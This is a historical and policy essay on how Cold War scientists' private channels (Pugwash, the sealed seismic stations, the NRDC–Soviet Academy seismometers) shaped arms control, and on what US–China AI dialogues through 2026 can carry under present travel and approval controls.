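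Soviet delegates to the second conference, in 1958, carried written directives, as Soviet scientists commonly did at international meetings. The practice continued when Moscow hosted the 1960 conference. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, finds that the Soviet speakers there argued for complete disarmament and an end to tests, as the party's guidelines required.

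Lüscher nevertheless argues that these scientists were loyal to their foreign colleagues as well as to the state, and that they used the party's vocabulary partly to keep the meetings going. This is a reasonable reading of Topchiev's report, but it is hard to confirm because people writing to their superiors would have sounded loyal whatever they thought.

### Approved speakers and their limits

Because the Soviet participants had their government's approval, they could tell Soviet leaders what Western scientists had said. Topchiev was often the link between the leaders of the Academy and the party, and he sometimes reported on his travels directly to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. An American who explained a point to him could expect some version of it to reach decision-makers. Byrnes, who was generally scathing about the Soviet government, thought Pugwash might have had considerable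 influence at the top of Soviet science and politics because many participants took their views to their leaders.

The same position limited what Topchiev could say. When he visited Russell in Wales in October 1956, Russell asked him about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev answered that he couldn't judge, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. This account comes from notes he wrote for officials in Moscow, so he may have spoken more frankly to Russell.

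An approved delegate could also end up defending a position that his government was undermining. In September 1961, Soviet scientists at the Pugwash meetings in Vermont proposed complete disarmament just as their government resumed nuclear testing. Byrnes writes that the clash almost destroyed the conference.

Scientists without government approval could go unheard even when they were well informed. Andrei Sakharov wrote letters to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982, as the Soviet authorities increasingly persecuted him. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, describes them as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and Pugwash's limits from inside the Soviet Union. He wrote the second letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it did not reach the West until months later.

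Whom a speaker represents matters less when the subject is technical. If a Soviet delegate said that a seismograph couldn't tell a small explosion from an earthquake at a certain distance, his listeners could check the recordings. But they had to know who had authorised him if he said that Moscow would accept inspections. Similarly, an American engineer can test a Chinese colleague's complaint that the incident form grades two similar escapes differently, even if a ministry suggested it, but she can't test his assurance that China would report incidents within 24 hours.

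### American citizens with official friends

The organisers of Pugwash wanted Americans who could reach their government without representing it. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, found that they postponed the Moscow conference, first planned for April 1960, because too few Americans "favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well" had accepted.

A second attempt was set for September, during the presidential election campaign. Several Americans withdrew because they feared that opponents would call them communist sympathisers. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who expected to advise John F. Kennedy if he won, explained the problem to Topchiev at a meeting in London. Topchiev tried to reassure the Americans that the Soviet leadership thought highly of Pugwash. This made them more nervous, because the approval that gave Soviet delegates their standing made the conference politically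 dangerous for the Americans.

Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first conference, made matters worse by accepting the Lenin Peace Prize that year and enjoying the publicity. The American group publicly distanced itself from him. The Continuing Committee agreed to separate participants from honorary guests and to bar anyone from issuing publicity without consulting it. Sachse describes the resulting policy as "private, but not secret". The conference finally opened in Moscow in late November, after the election. Advisers to the American government, including George Kistiakowsky, Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, came to later meetings too.

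These Americans could tell officials what they had heard, but they couldn't commit the government to anything. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States, although no court has convicted anyone under it. American intelligence officers interviewed some scientists on their return from the Soviet Union. The interviews were voluntary, and scientists who declined could normally still make the next trip.

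Byrnes's committee worked with the State Department but sometimes disagreed with it, and it couldn't order a university to accept anyone. Soviet officials found this independence hard to believe, and a private citizen whom Washington could disown still risked arrest as a spy in Moscow. Marshall Shulman, an associate of Harvard's Russian Research Center, was in Moscow in October 1966 to discuss disarmament with academics. During his visit, the Soviet government newspaper *Izvestia* accused him of blackmail and espionage. *Exchange Official Scores 'Izvestia'* (1966), a student newspaper's report, quotes Byrnes's protest to the Soviet education ministry against this "unwarranted and irresponsible" attack.

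The British government moved closer to the Soviet practice once officials found Pugwash useful. It first dismissed Pugwash as a communist front, then asked John Cockcroft, a senior atomic scientist, to assemble a reliable team for Moscow. By 1962, according to Sachse, the Foreign Office backed two conferences in England and tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what they said.

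### Who takes part from China

In May 2026, four experienced Chinese participants in Track II dialogues appeared on *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, hosted guests from Tongji University, Fudan University and Alibaba's research institute. They discussed the need for shared terms and what industry could add from first-hand experience.

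University centres like CISS often have close ties to officials. The founding director of CISS was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Other participants work for the state more directly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, belongs to the industry ministry, so one of its researchers could take the incident form straight to officials who might have to write the reporting rules.

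| Participant | Example | Tie to the state | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | CISS | State university, often with former officials | The university approves official trips |
| State institute | CAICT | Belongs to a ministry | The institute or its ministry approves official trips |
| Company | Alibaba | Private employer | Officials reportedly approve travel by important AI staff |
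| Independent group | Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in Beijing | No ministry runs it | No general rule for its own meetings is public |

Under the general rules for official travel, staff of Chinese public universities and institutes need their employer's approval for the purpose and itinerary of a trip, and they usually write a report afterwards. In 2016 the party and government relaxed these rules for academics by exempting research trips from the quotas that limit how often officials may go abroad. Since 2017, most foreign non-profits without an office in China, including American think tanks, have also needed a Chinese partner and have had to file their plans with the authorities before holding an event there.

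Much less is public about AI dialogues. In 2025, Chinese officials reportedly advised AI researchers to report whom they met in the United States. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work, but it doesn't require a report on every meeting. Universities and ministries don't publish delegates' reports or any instructions given to delegates, so outsiders can't tell whether a Tsinghua professor has a brief like Topchiev's or only permission to travel. This probably varies with the subject and the employer.

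The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China's AI safety researchers internationally, appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes founded by other governments. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It is very unlikely to have claimed to represent China without official support.

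The association gives foreigners a point of contact, which they otherwise lack. An American organiser can ask it which institution tests models for dangerous behaviour, and its members can take a proposal to several ministries. But it has much less authority than the Soviet Academy had. The Academy employed its scientists, nominated them for exchanges and signed agreements on their behalf. The association has no public power to license delegates or collect their reports, and it can't order DeepSeek to send an engineer.

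### The Geneva talks of 2024

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI. Both delegations had the approval they needed, but the meeting achieved little. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Washington brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

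The contrast was less complete than this suggests. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, but the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator also sent people. Two policy officials led the American delegation. Still, Singer, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who convenes Track II dialogues, is probably right that the two sides had prepared for different conversations. In the Brookings conversation, Ryan Hass called the talks "shambolic".

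Diplomats could have agreed in Geneva that the two countries should warn each other about AI accidents, but they would have needed someone who had seen a model behave in unintended ways to decide what counts as an accident.

Beijing may also have had suitable engineers and chosen not to send them because it wanted to talk about chips. In that case, a better-qualified delegation would not have changed much. China has since shown that it has people with the technical skills. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Singer recommends starting the next official talks with how to test models, and having the US government prepare for them with AI companies. He would also exclude some details from the talks, such as the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive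 data.

### Deniability and weight

In the Brookings conversation, R. David Edelman explained why deniability is useful by comparing Track II with a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity in which he had taken part. The experts tried to work out where policy was heading and find common ground, and governments could then adopt some of their conclusions or walk away. An official can let such a group explore a notification deadline without telling Congress or the Politburo that the country has offered one.

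Sceptics reply that a group without state backing has no influence, because ministries can ignore it and the other side may suspect that it can deliver nothing. Soviet behaviour in 1960 partly supports this. Topchiev and Pavlichenko put up with two postponements and the American demands about publicity because, in Sachse's account, they wanted to reach decision-makers in Washington. They would have had little reason to do so for Americans with no influence there.

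But Wiesner had influence in 1960 without a mandate. He held no post in the incoming administration and could promise nothing, yet Soviet officials had good reason to think that Kennedy would listen to him. Edelman's example also combines deniability with government backing, since governments choose the members of UN expert groups. The sceptics are right that promises are worthless unless a government backs them. Their objection is weaker for a technical idea. If somebody officials trust brings them the idea, they can have their own staff test it, whoever proposed it. Edelman accepts that Track II can never claim more access than official talks, and hopes only that it contributes better ideas.

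The Chinese government also has less deniability than the American one. The White House can plausibly say that it had never heard of a professor's proposal. Beijing would find that harder if a state university had approved the trip and received a report on it. A Chinese participant therefore has more reason to be careful, because both foreigners and superiors at home may mistake a passing remark for policy. The two engineers could reduce that risk by writing down only the text of the form, without recording who suggested each line.

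## Cold War proposals that passed through the controls

American and Soviet scientists who met privately gave their governments at least three technical ideas for limiting nuclear arms. In 1962 they proposed sealed seismic stations to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, from 1964 they discussed limits on missile defence, and in 1986 they put seismometers near a Soviet test site. The two governments had already tried official talks in 1958, with scientists they chose themselves.

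### The conference of experts, 1958

A nuclear test ban is of little use to a country that can't tell whether its rival is still testing. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to detect secret tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a ban was a political matter, but he agreed in May, and the experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

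*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the United States sent three scientists to the meeting with about a dozen advisers and only three fairly junior State Department observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Washington wanted to find out whether a test ban treaty was feasible, while Moscow regarded the meeting as a formality before a treaty.

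The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and under the sea, but deep underground tests can be detected only by their seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. The conference accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. Analysts need clear recordings from several stations to see the difference, and only stations fairly close to a small explosion can record it clearly.

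The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT). William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, which he thought could do the same at five kilotons. The experts adopted a version of his plan. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the network was supposed to locate such events within a radius of about five miles.

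They disagreed on what to do about the other 10 per cent. Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year and the Americans about 100. The Western delegations wanted every such event inspected, while the Soviet delegation wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The experts also had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, which the United States had set off in Nevada in 1957. American tests in October 1958 suggested that perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size as the experts had assumed. The American negotiator told Tsarapkin this in January 1959, after treaty talks based on the experts' report had begun. According to Physics Today, technical meetings later that year ended in open controversy, with scientists interpreting the data along national lines.

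The 1958 experts met all five conditions for a working channel. They had permission to talk, a place to meet, public money, access to secret data and governments waiting for their report. In under eight weeks they designed a monitoring network in more detail than any private meeting could have produced. But each delegation also had to defend its government's position, which made it hard for either to change its mind when the evidence changed.

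### Sealed seismic stations, 1962

By 1962 the test ban talks were stuck on inspections. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In January 1962 it walked out of the three-power talks after 353 meetings. At new talks in Geneva, under the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a Soviet delegate argued that each country's own instruments were enough. He pointed out that stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan had recorded an American underground explosion in New Mexico.

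That summer there were two Pugwash conferences in England. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, describes the first, in Cambridge, as a small, informal meeting on disarmament. *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), a participant's private record, puts the attendance at perhaps 50. The second, larger meeting opened in London at the start of September. By most accounts, three Americans and three Soviets drafted a joint proposal there for automatic seismic stations, which soon became known as "black boxes".

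Each station would have a seismometer, a clock and a recorder inside a sealed case, and the host country would not need to admit resident foreign staff. The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, explained that the stations would stand in the main earthquake zones and that an international body, or the other side, would control the equipment and data collection. Whoever collected the recordings could check the seals for tampering and confirm that the station had registered large distant earthquakes recorded elsewhere, so a host that switched it off or substituted a false recording would probably be caught.

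The seal addressed a problem from 1958, when Western experts refused to rely on Soviet-run stations because someone could swap a few wires and make the upward first movement from an explosion look like the downward one from an earthquake. An American government panel had already recommended unmanned stations in 1959. The London paper added a safeguard against tampering, and Soviet scientists had put their names to it.

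Moscow adopted the idea within about three months. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The same day, a British minister told Parliament in a written answer that unmanned stations could help with detection and, if well sited, with identification (Hansard, 1962). He added that they couldn't identify every event, so some inspections would still be necessary.

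By January, four months after the London meeting, American and Soviet officials were discussing the proposal, including where to put the boxes. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations and agreed to send their data to an international centre. William Foster, the American disarmament chief, then read out suggestions for automatic stations in the United States.

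The two countries still could not agree on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would accept three a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the United States at first considered 10 to 12 necessary, then came down to 10 and finally to seven, where the talks deadlocked. Khrushchev also felt cheated because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied saying this.

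Better instruments could have reduced the number of suspicious events, but seismology couldn't determine how many inspections each government would accept. Soviet leaders saw every inspection as a chance for espionage. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. In August 1963 the governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, so it required neither boxes nor inspections. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network. By then the chance for a complete ban had passed, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

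The controls did little to obstruct the proposal. The Soviet authors had exit permission, and private donors paid for Pugwash. Earthquake seismology was mostly open science, so the group could describe a station without disclosing a secret. Both governments received the idea, and one formally offered it to the other. The proposal failed over a disagreement that its authors could not have settled.

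### Missile defence, 1964 to 1972

In the second case, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued at the Pugwash conference of January 1964 that missile defences would speed up the arms race because an attacker could cheaply outbuild them. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that in other conversations that year, American scientists argued that such systems wouldn't work against a determined adversary. He says such talks sometimes amounted to an informal back channel between the governments.

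Uncertainty made the problem worse. A defence takes years to build, and the other side's planners can't be sure how well it will work, so they assume it will work well and add missiles early. Suppose a country wants 200 warheads to get through and expects its rival's defence to stop half, so it builds 400. If the defence stops only one in ten, 360 get through, and the rival is worse off than if it had built no defence.

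Most Soviet participants were unconvinced at first. Their government was building a defence around Moscow, and they thought weapons that protected people were obviously better than weapons that killed people. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made the same point angrily to President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in June 1967.

Soviet opinion was already shifting. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept an American offer to limit missile defences, and asked permission to publish the argument, which the leadership refused. When Paul Doty's group of American scientists visited Moscow at the end of that year, they found the academicians much more willing to discuss limits. The programme of the next Pugwash conference in the Soviet Union, *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR*, included "Problems of a freeze on offensive and defensive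 systems". The conference took place in October 1969, and official arms talks opened in Helsinki the next month.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. The treaty closely followed the scientists' logic, but that does not prove that they caused it, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. The Moscow system was expensive and had technical problems. The United States had begun fitting several warheads to each missile, which made any defence easier to overwhelm. In 1969 the Senate had also narrowly let an American defence go ahead, which gave Soviet leaders a programme to limit through negotiation. Sakharov's case also weakens the evidence for Pugwash's influence, because he reached the American conclusion without attending its meetings.

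The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has studied these contacts in depth, gives them considerable credit for changing Soviet minds. The evidence for this is stronger for the scientists than for the leaders. Soviet academicians heard the argument from Americans with access to secret programmes several years before the Soviet government accepted it. It is much harder to show that the Politburo would have refused a treaty if the academicians hadn't heard it.

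Because of the contacts, some scientists already knew the case against missile defences when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences in space, in 1983. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, recall that a new committee of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking American colleagues whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Roald Sagdeev, who later chaired the Soviet committee, led studies that recommended that Moscow answer with cheap countermeasures rather than copy the American programme. He and the committee's founder, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, had learned from talks with senior American physicists in the two academies' arms control committees. But Soviet reviews of the country's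 own proposals for space defences had already exposed similar weaknesses.

Secrecy was the main control in this case, and cleared scientists such as Ruina could work within it. Soviet travel rules hampered the channel more, because they stopped people like Sakharov, who knew the weapons programme from the inside and already agreed with the Americans, from going abroad.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

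In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop nuclear testing from 6 August and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that nobody could verify such a halt. It also accused the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had an idea for testing the first claim. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he says he first thought of putting seismic stations only around the Nevada test site. He realised nobody would pay for a scheme that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, and a colleague suggested putting stations in both countries. In early 1986 he showed a Soviet diplomat in Washington draft letters to Reagan and Gorbachev.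 The diplomat insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium, which ended that attempt.

Scientists succeeded where the embassy had not. Velikhov had suggested a similar idea, a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985. Frank von Hippel of the Federation of American Scientists helped him organise a workshop in Moscow the following May, where Cochran presented his plan. On 28 May Velikhov signed an agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences with Adrian DeWind, NRDC's chairman. Each country would have three stations around its main test site, staffed by people from both countries.

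#### Permission in Moscow and Washington

Before going to Moscow, DeWind and Cochran briefed the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, whom DeWind knew. Whitehead wrote back asking them to keep American policy in mind. He neither endorsed the project nor told them not to go, and they took that as permission to proceed.

The export licence for the seismometers was surprisingly easy to get. It took a little more than a week, according to Cochran (1987) in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, and von Hippel and colleagues credit DeWind's connections in the administration. There was also some precedent, since in 1970 the Commerce Department had licensed the export to the Soviet Union of five digital seismic recording systems, which GAO describes as exploration equipment.

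Soviet permission was less certain than the signed agreement suggested. The defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring nuclear tests, according to *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history that draws on the records of the Soviet institute involved. Cochran said in 1987 that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by the time he signed. In 2026 Cochran recalled that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

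The American team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not go to the test site area. Velikhov was in hospital, so Cochran negotiated a memorandum with another academician, stating that the research did not need to record nuclear weapons tests. Soviet officials could approve the research on those terms, and on 9 July the two teams set up the first station at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that within days Velikhov and Cochran had met the Soviet leader and announced a return visit to Nevada.

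NRDC had no trouble raising money. It raised about $1 million in three weeks, mostly from foundations. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimates NRDC's first-year costs at $2.4 million.

#### What the stations measured

By the end of August three stations surrounded the Soviet test site, each roughly 200 kilometres away. The teams began with portable instruments on the surface, many on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Soviet crews then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where wind and traffic disturb instruments less. The Americans installed more than $600,000 worth of new seismic and computer equipment, which recorded vibrations of up to 100 cycles a second. High frequencies help analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

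The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and required the stations to shut down around each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and returned the day after to let the staff restart them. Getting staff back was slow, and in the first weeks the stations were not operating about half the time.

The shutdowns did less damage than one might expect. The project was meant to show that secret tests would be noticed, and NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before. While running, the stations could also record American tests in Nevada. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. Since the US government knew the size of its own explosions, it could use those recordings to calculate the loss and correct its estimates of Soviet explosions.

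That correction mattered for the charge of cheating. The rock under the Soviet site absorbs less of a seismic wave than the rock under Nevada. Amramina and Pilipenko report that an explosion at the Soviet site should produce recordings more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada, measured at the same distance. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so doubling the recorded amplitude adds about 0.3 to the magnitude, while a tenfold increase in an explosion's energy adds roughly 0.8. An analyst who ignored the difference in rock would overestimate the energy by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful 150-kiloton test would look like one of more than 350 kilotons.

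Cochran's *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (1989) describes how the teams set off three chemical explosions in September 1987 to test the stations' sensitivity. The charges were 10 and 20 tons, and the stations recorded them clearly. Ten tons is less than a thousandth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A country could still have muffled a small test by setting it off in a large cavern, and specialists continued to argue about how well high-frequency seismic waves would reveal such a test elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

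#### The visas

American visa conditions caused the worst delay. NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to come in September 1986 and choose sites around the Nevada test site. The administration let the planned departure date pass, then told them they could see the proposed sites only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. CORRTEX was the administration's preferred method of measuring explosions, and it times the shock wave with a cable buried within tens of metres of the bomb. The Soviet government saw the demonstration as an attempt to reopen the 1974 treaty and would not let the seismologists take part.

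The seismologists could therefore spend only seven days in the United States and could not visit the sites. In November the two teams met in La Jolla, California, and chose the three locations from slides, rock samples and geological maps. In February 1987 an American team set up temporary instruments at those locations without Soviet colleagues. NRDC invited three more Soviet seismologists for two months, and the administration imposed the same conditions.

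Velikhov tried to end the impasse by holding a workshop in Moscow on measuring explosions. He invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, but they did not come. Cochran complained that Americans had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. Soviet seismologists did not work at the American stations until 1988, when they brought their own recording system.

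#### The official response

Congress responded before the administration did. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, calls the result "an absolute shock to the system" in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. NRDC believed the stations had persuaded key moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Negotiators dropped the provision just before that autumn's summit in Iceland, and a testing moratorium did not become law until October 1992.

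In 1988 the two governments began their own experiments, each measuring a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with both CORRTEX and seismology. A protocol of June 1990 provided for inspections and for the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting a test. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) credits the official negotiations of 1982 to 1990 with changing attitudes to Soviet compliance. NRDC's project was not solely responsible for the protocol, since the administration had wanted stricter verification of the 1974 treaty from the start, though by its own method. Congress eventually gave the private stations official support by quietly moving them to the Air Force's budget, and the Scripps team carried on the work.

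### The dispute over influence

On a sceptical reading, leaders do what they already want and scientists give them a respectable way to do it. Khrushchev offered the black boxes two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when he had strong reasons to seek an agreement. Gorbachev had stopped testing before NRDC proposed anything. Von Hippel (2013) admits that in 1983 and 1984 the Americans did not know that Velikhov belonged to a group of Gorbachev's advisers who wanted to end the nuclear arms race. The visitors who thought they were persuading Moscow may have been helping one Soviet faction carry out what it had already decided to do. Cochran himself says that Velikhov was using the Americans to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness.

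Participants also wrote much of the record, and they remember successes more readily than failures. Pugwash Newsletter (1964) said there was "little doubt" that its conferences had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1962. It cited the close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and those discussed at the official talks in Geneva. But the ideas could equally have travelled from Geneva to Pugwash, since many of the same people followed both.

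Unsuccessful proposals get less attention. In the late 1980s, an American–Soviet study group worked out how to estimate a country's past plutonium production from traces in the graphite of its old reactors. A US government laboratory confirmed that the method worked, but no arms control agreement has used it. The group also proposed a way to verify that warheads had been dismantled, and the Energy Department questioned whether this was worth doing. Nobody seems to have counted all the proposals that came out of such meetings, so their success rate is unknown.

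Historians of these contacts have answers to both objections. Evangelista's outline for a talk, Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, sorts the movements' results into successes, partial successes and failures. His earlier article, *The paradox of state strength*, argues that disarmament advocates working across borders had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 they were freer to campaign but less effective. If leaders had only been acting on their own wishes, a change in the scientists' access to them should have mattered less. Almost everything else in Soviet politics also changed in those years, which weakens the comparison.

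Gorbachev wanted a test ban, but he also needed a way to achieve one. His military and weapons ministries opposed the monitoring that might have made a ban credible. Velikhov's agreement with a private American group gave Gorbachev a way to show that monitoring was possible without waiting for a treaty. Amramina and Pilipenko, who think the project had political effects, concede that it taught specialists little. Both countries' seismologists already knew about the difference in the rock. The project was valuable because it showed politicians and the public what the specialists knew, which made it harder for officials to choose whichever expert opinion suited them.

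Of the three cases, the black boxes are the best evidence of influence, because the proposal was specific and Moscow offered something very similar within months. The missile defence talks are the weakest evidence, because the leaders had many other reasons to sign. A later case is clearer than any of them. At a private workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, that Moscow sell uranium from dismantled warheads as reactor fuel. The two governments adopted the idea, and between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought fuel made from 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium.

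### How the controls gave way

Governments waived controls when a senior person wanted the project to go ahead and the exception was small. The American export licence covered a known list of instruments for one purpose. The Soviet Union closed much of its territory to visitors, but its officials let foreigners work about 200 kilometres from a nuclear test site without opening the site itself.

Scientists got around other controls by changing their plans. They chose the Nevada sites from photographs and gave up recording Soviet tests. *A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021) reports that organisers of joint earthquake research similarly sent junior researchers in place of well-known ones when Washington cut back scientific contacts after the invasion of Afghanistan. One of them, Shamita Das, ordered a Japanese computer for her work in Moscow. She expected the technology embargo to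 stop it, but it arrived and she never had to give it back.

Because of these adjustments, the Soviet seismologists lost more than a year of work at the American stations, and the Kazakh stations did not record the Soviet explosions that would have interested seismologists most. No adjustment could have allowed Sakharov to attend a Pugwash conference.

Some projects could not be scaled down. In 1985 an international ocean drilling programme invited the Soviet academy to join as a full partner, with the approval of the State, Commerce and Defense departments. The Scientist's *US Disinvites Soviets From Ocean Research* reports that in February 1987, days before the signing ceremony in Moscow, Pentagon officials asked for the invitation to be reconsidered because they worried about what Soviet scientists might learn aboard the drill ship. Unlike a seismologist, who could choose a site from a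 map, a partner in the drilling programme had to be on the ship. The United States withdrew the invitation.

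## What AI channels can still carry under present restrictions

The seismic stations in Kazakhstan were visible proof that a private proposal had been accepted. AI channels have produced less evidence of results. In mid-2026 the Asia Society found only one concrete understanding on AI between the American and Chinese governments. It dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

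### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University had by then been holding a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for five years, so it is the most obvious unofficial source for the Lima statement. In December 2020 Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general and then president of Brookings, published a joint article about the dialogue. It addressed similar questions, including which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how humans should supervise such weapons. The two institutions have also published a glossary of AI terms, which helps when the same word means different things in Washington and Beijing.

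Some members also published advice for their governments. IAPS's paper on Track II topics, dated 2 May 2024, cites two articles in which Ryan Hass and co-authors suggested subjects for official talks on AI. The two delegations met in Geneva 12 days later and could have read the suggestions, though nothing public shows that they used them.

The American participants don't claim much more than this. In the Brookings conversation, neither Hass nor R. David Edelman took credit for the Geneva talks or the Lima statement.

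The independent evidence suggests that the statement came mainly from the governments themselves. The United States had the idea before the official meeting in Geneva. Its 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement. The unofficial dialogue may have helped more in Beijing, where Fu Ying could explain to former colleagues what the Americans wanted, but no public document shows that it did.

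The Lima statement does not specify any system, measurement or inspection, so an engineer could not test whether either country was keeping to it.

The Track II group on the digital economy left a clearer record in its consensus agreement of October 2025, which officials can read without relying on a participant's memory. The agreement shows that such a group could still meet in Beijing and agree on wording, but no public evidence seems to connect it to a decision by either government.

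### The official talks of 2026

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with President Xi to restart government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement at first, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and could start within four to eight weeks.

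They took about four months. Bessent already led the trade negotiations with China, and the AI talks became part of them. Stanciuc reported that on 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism.

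Xi was in Washington that week, and by 26 September both governments had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines "incident". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, calls the Chinese statement "light on details" and reports that the two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications.

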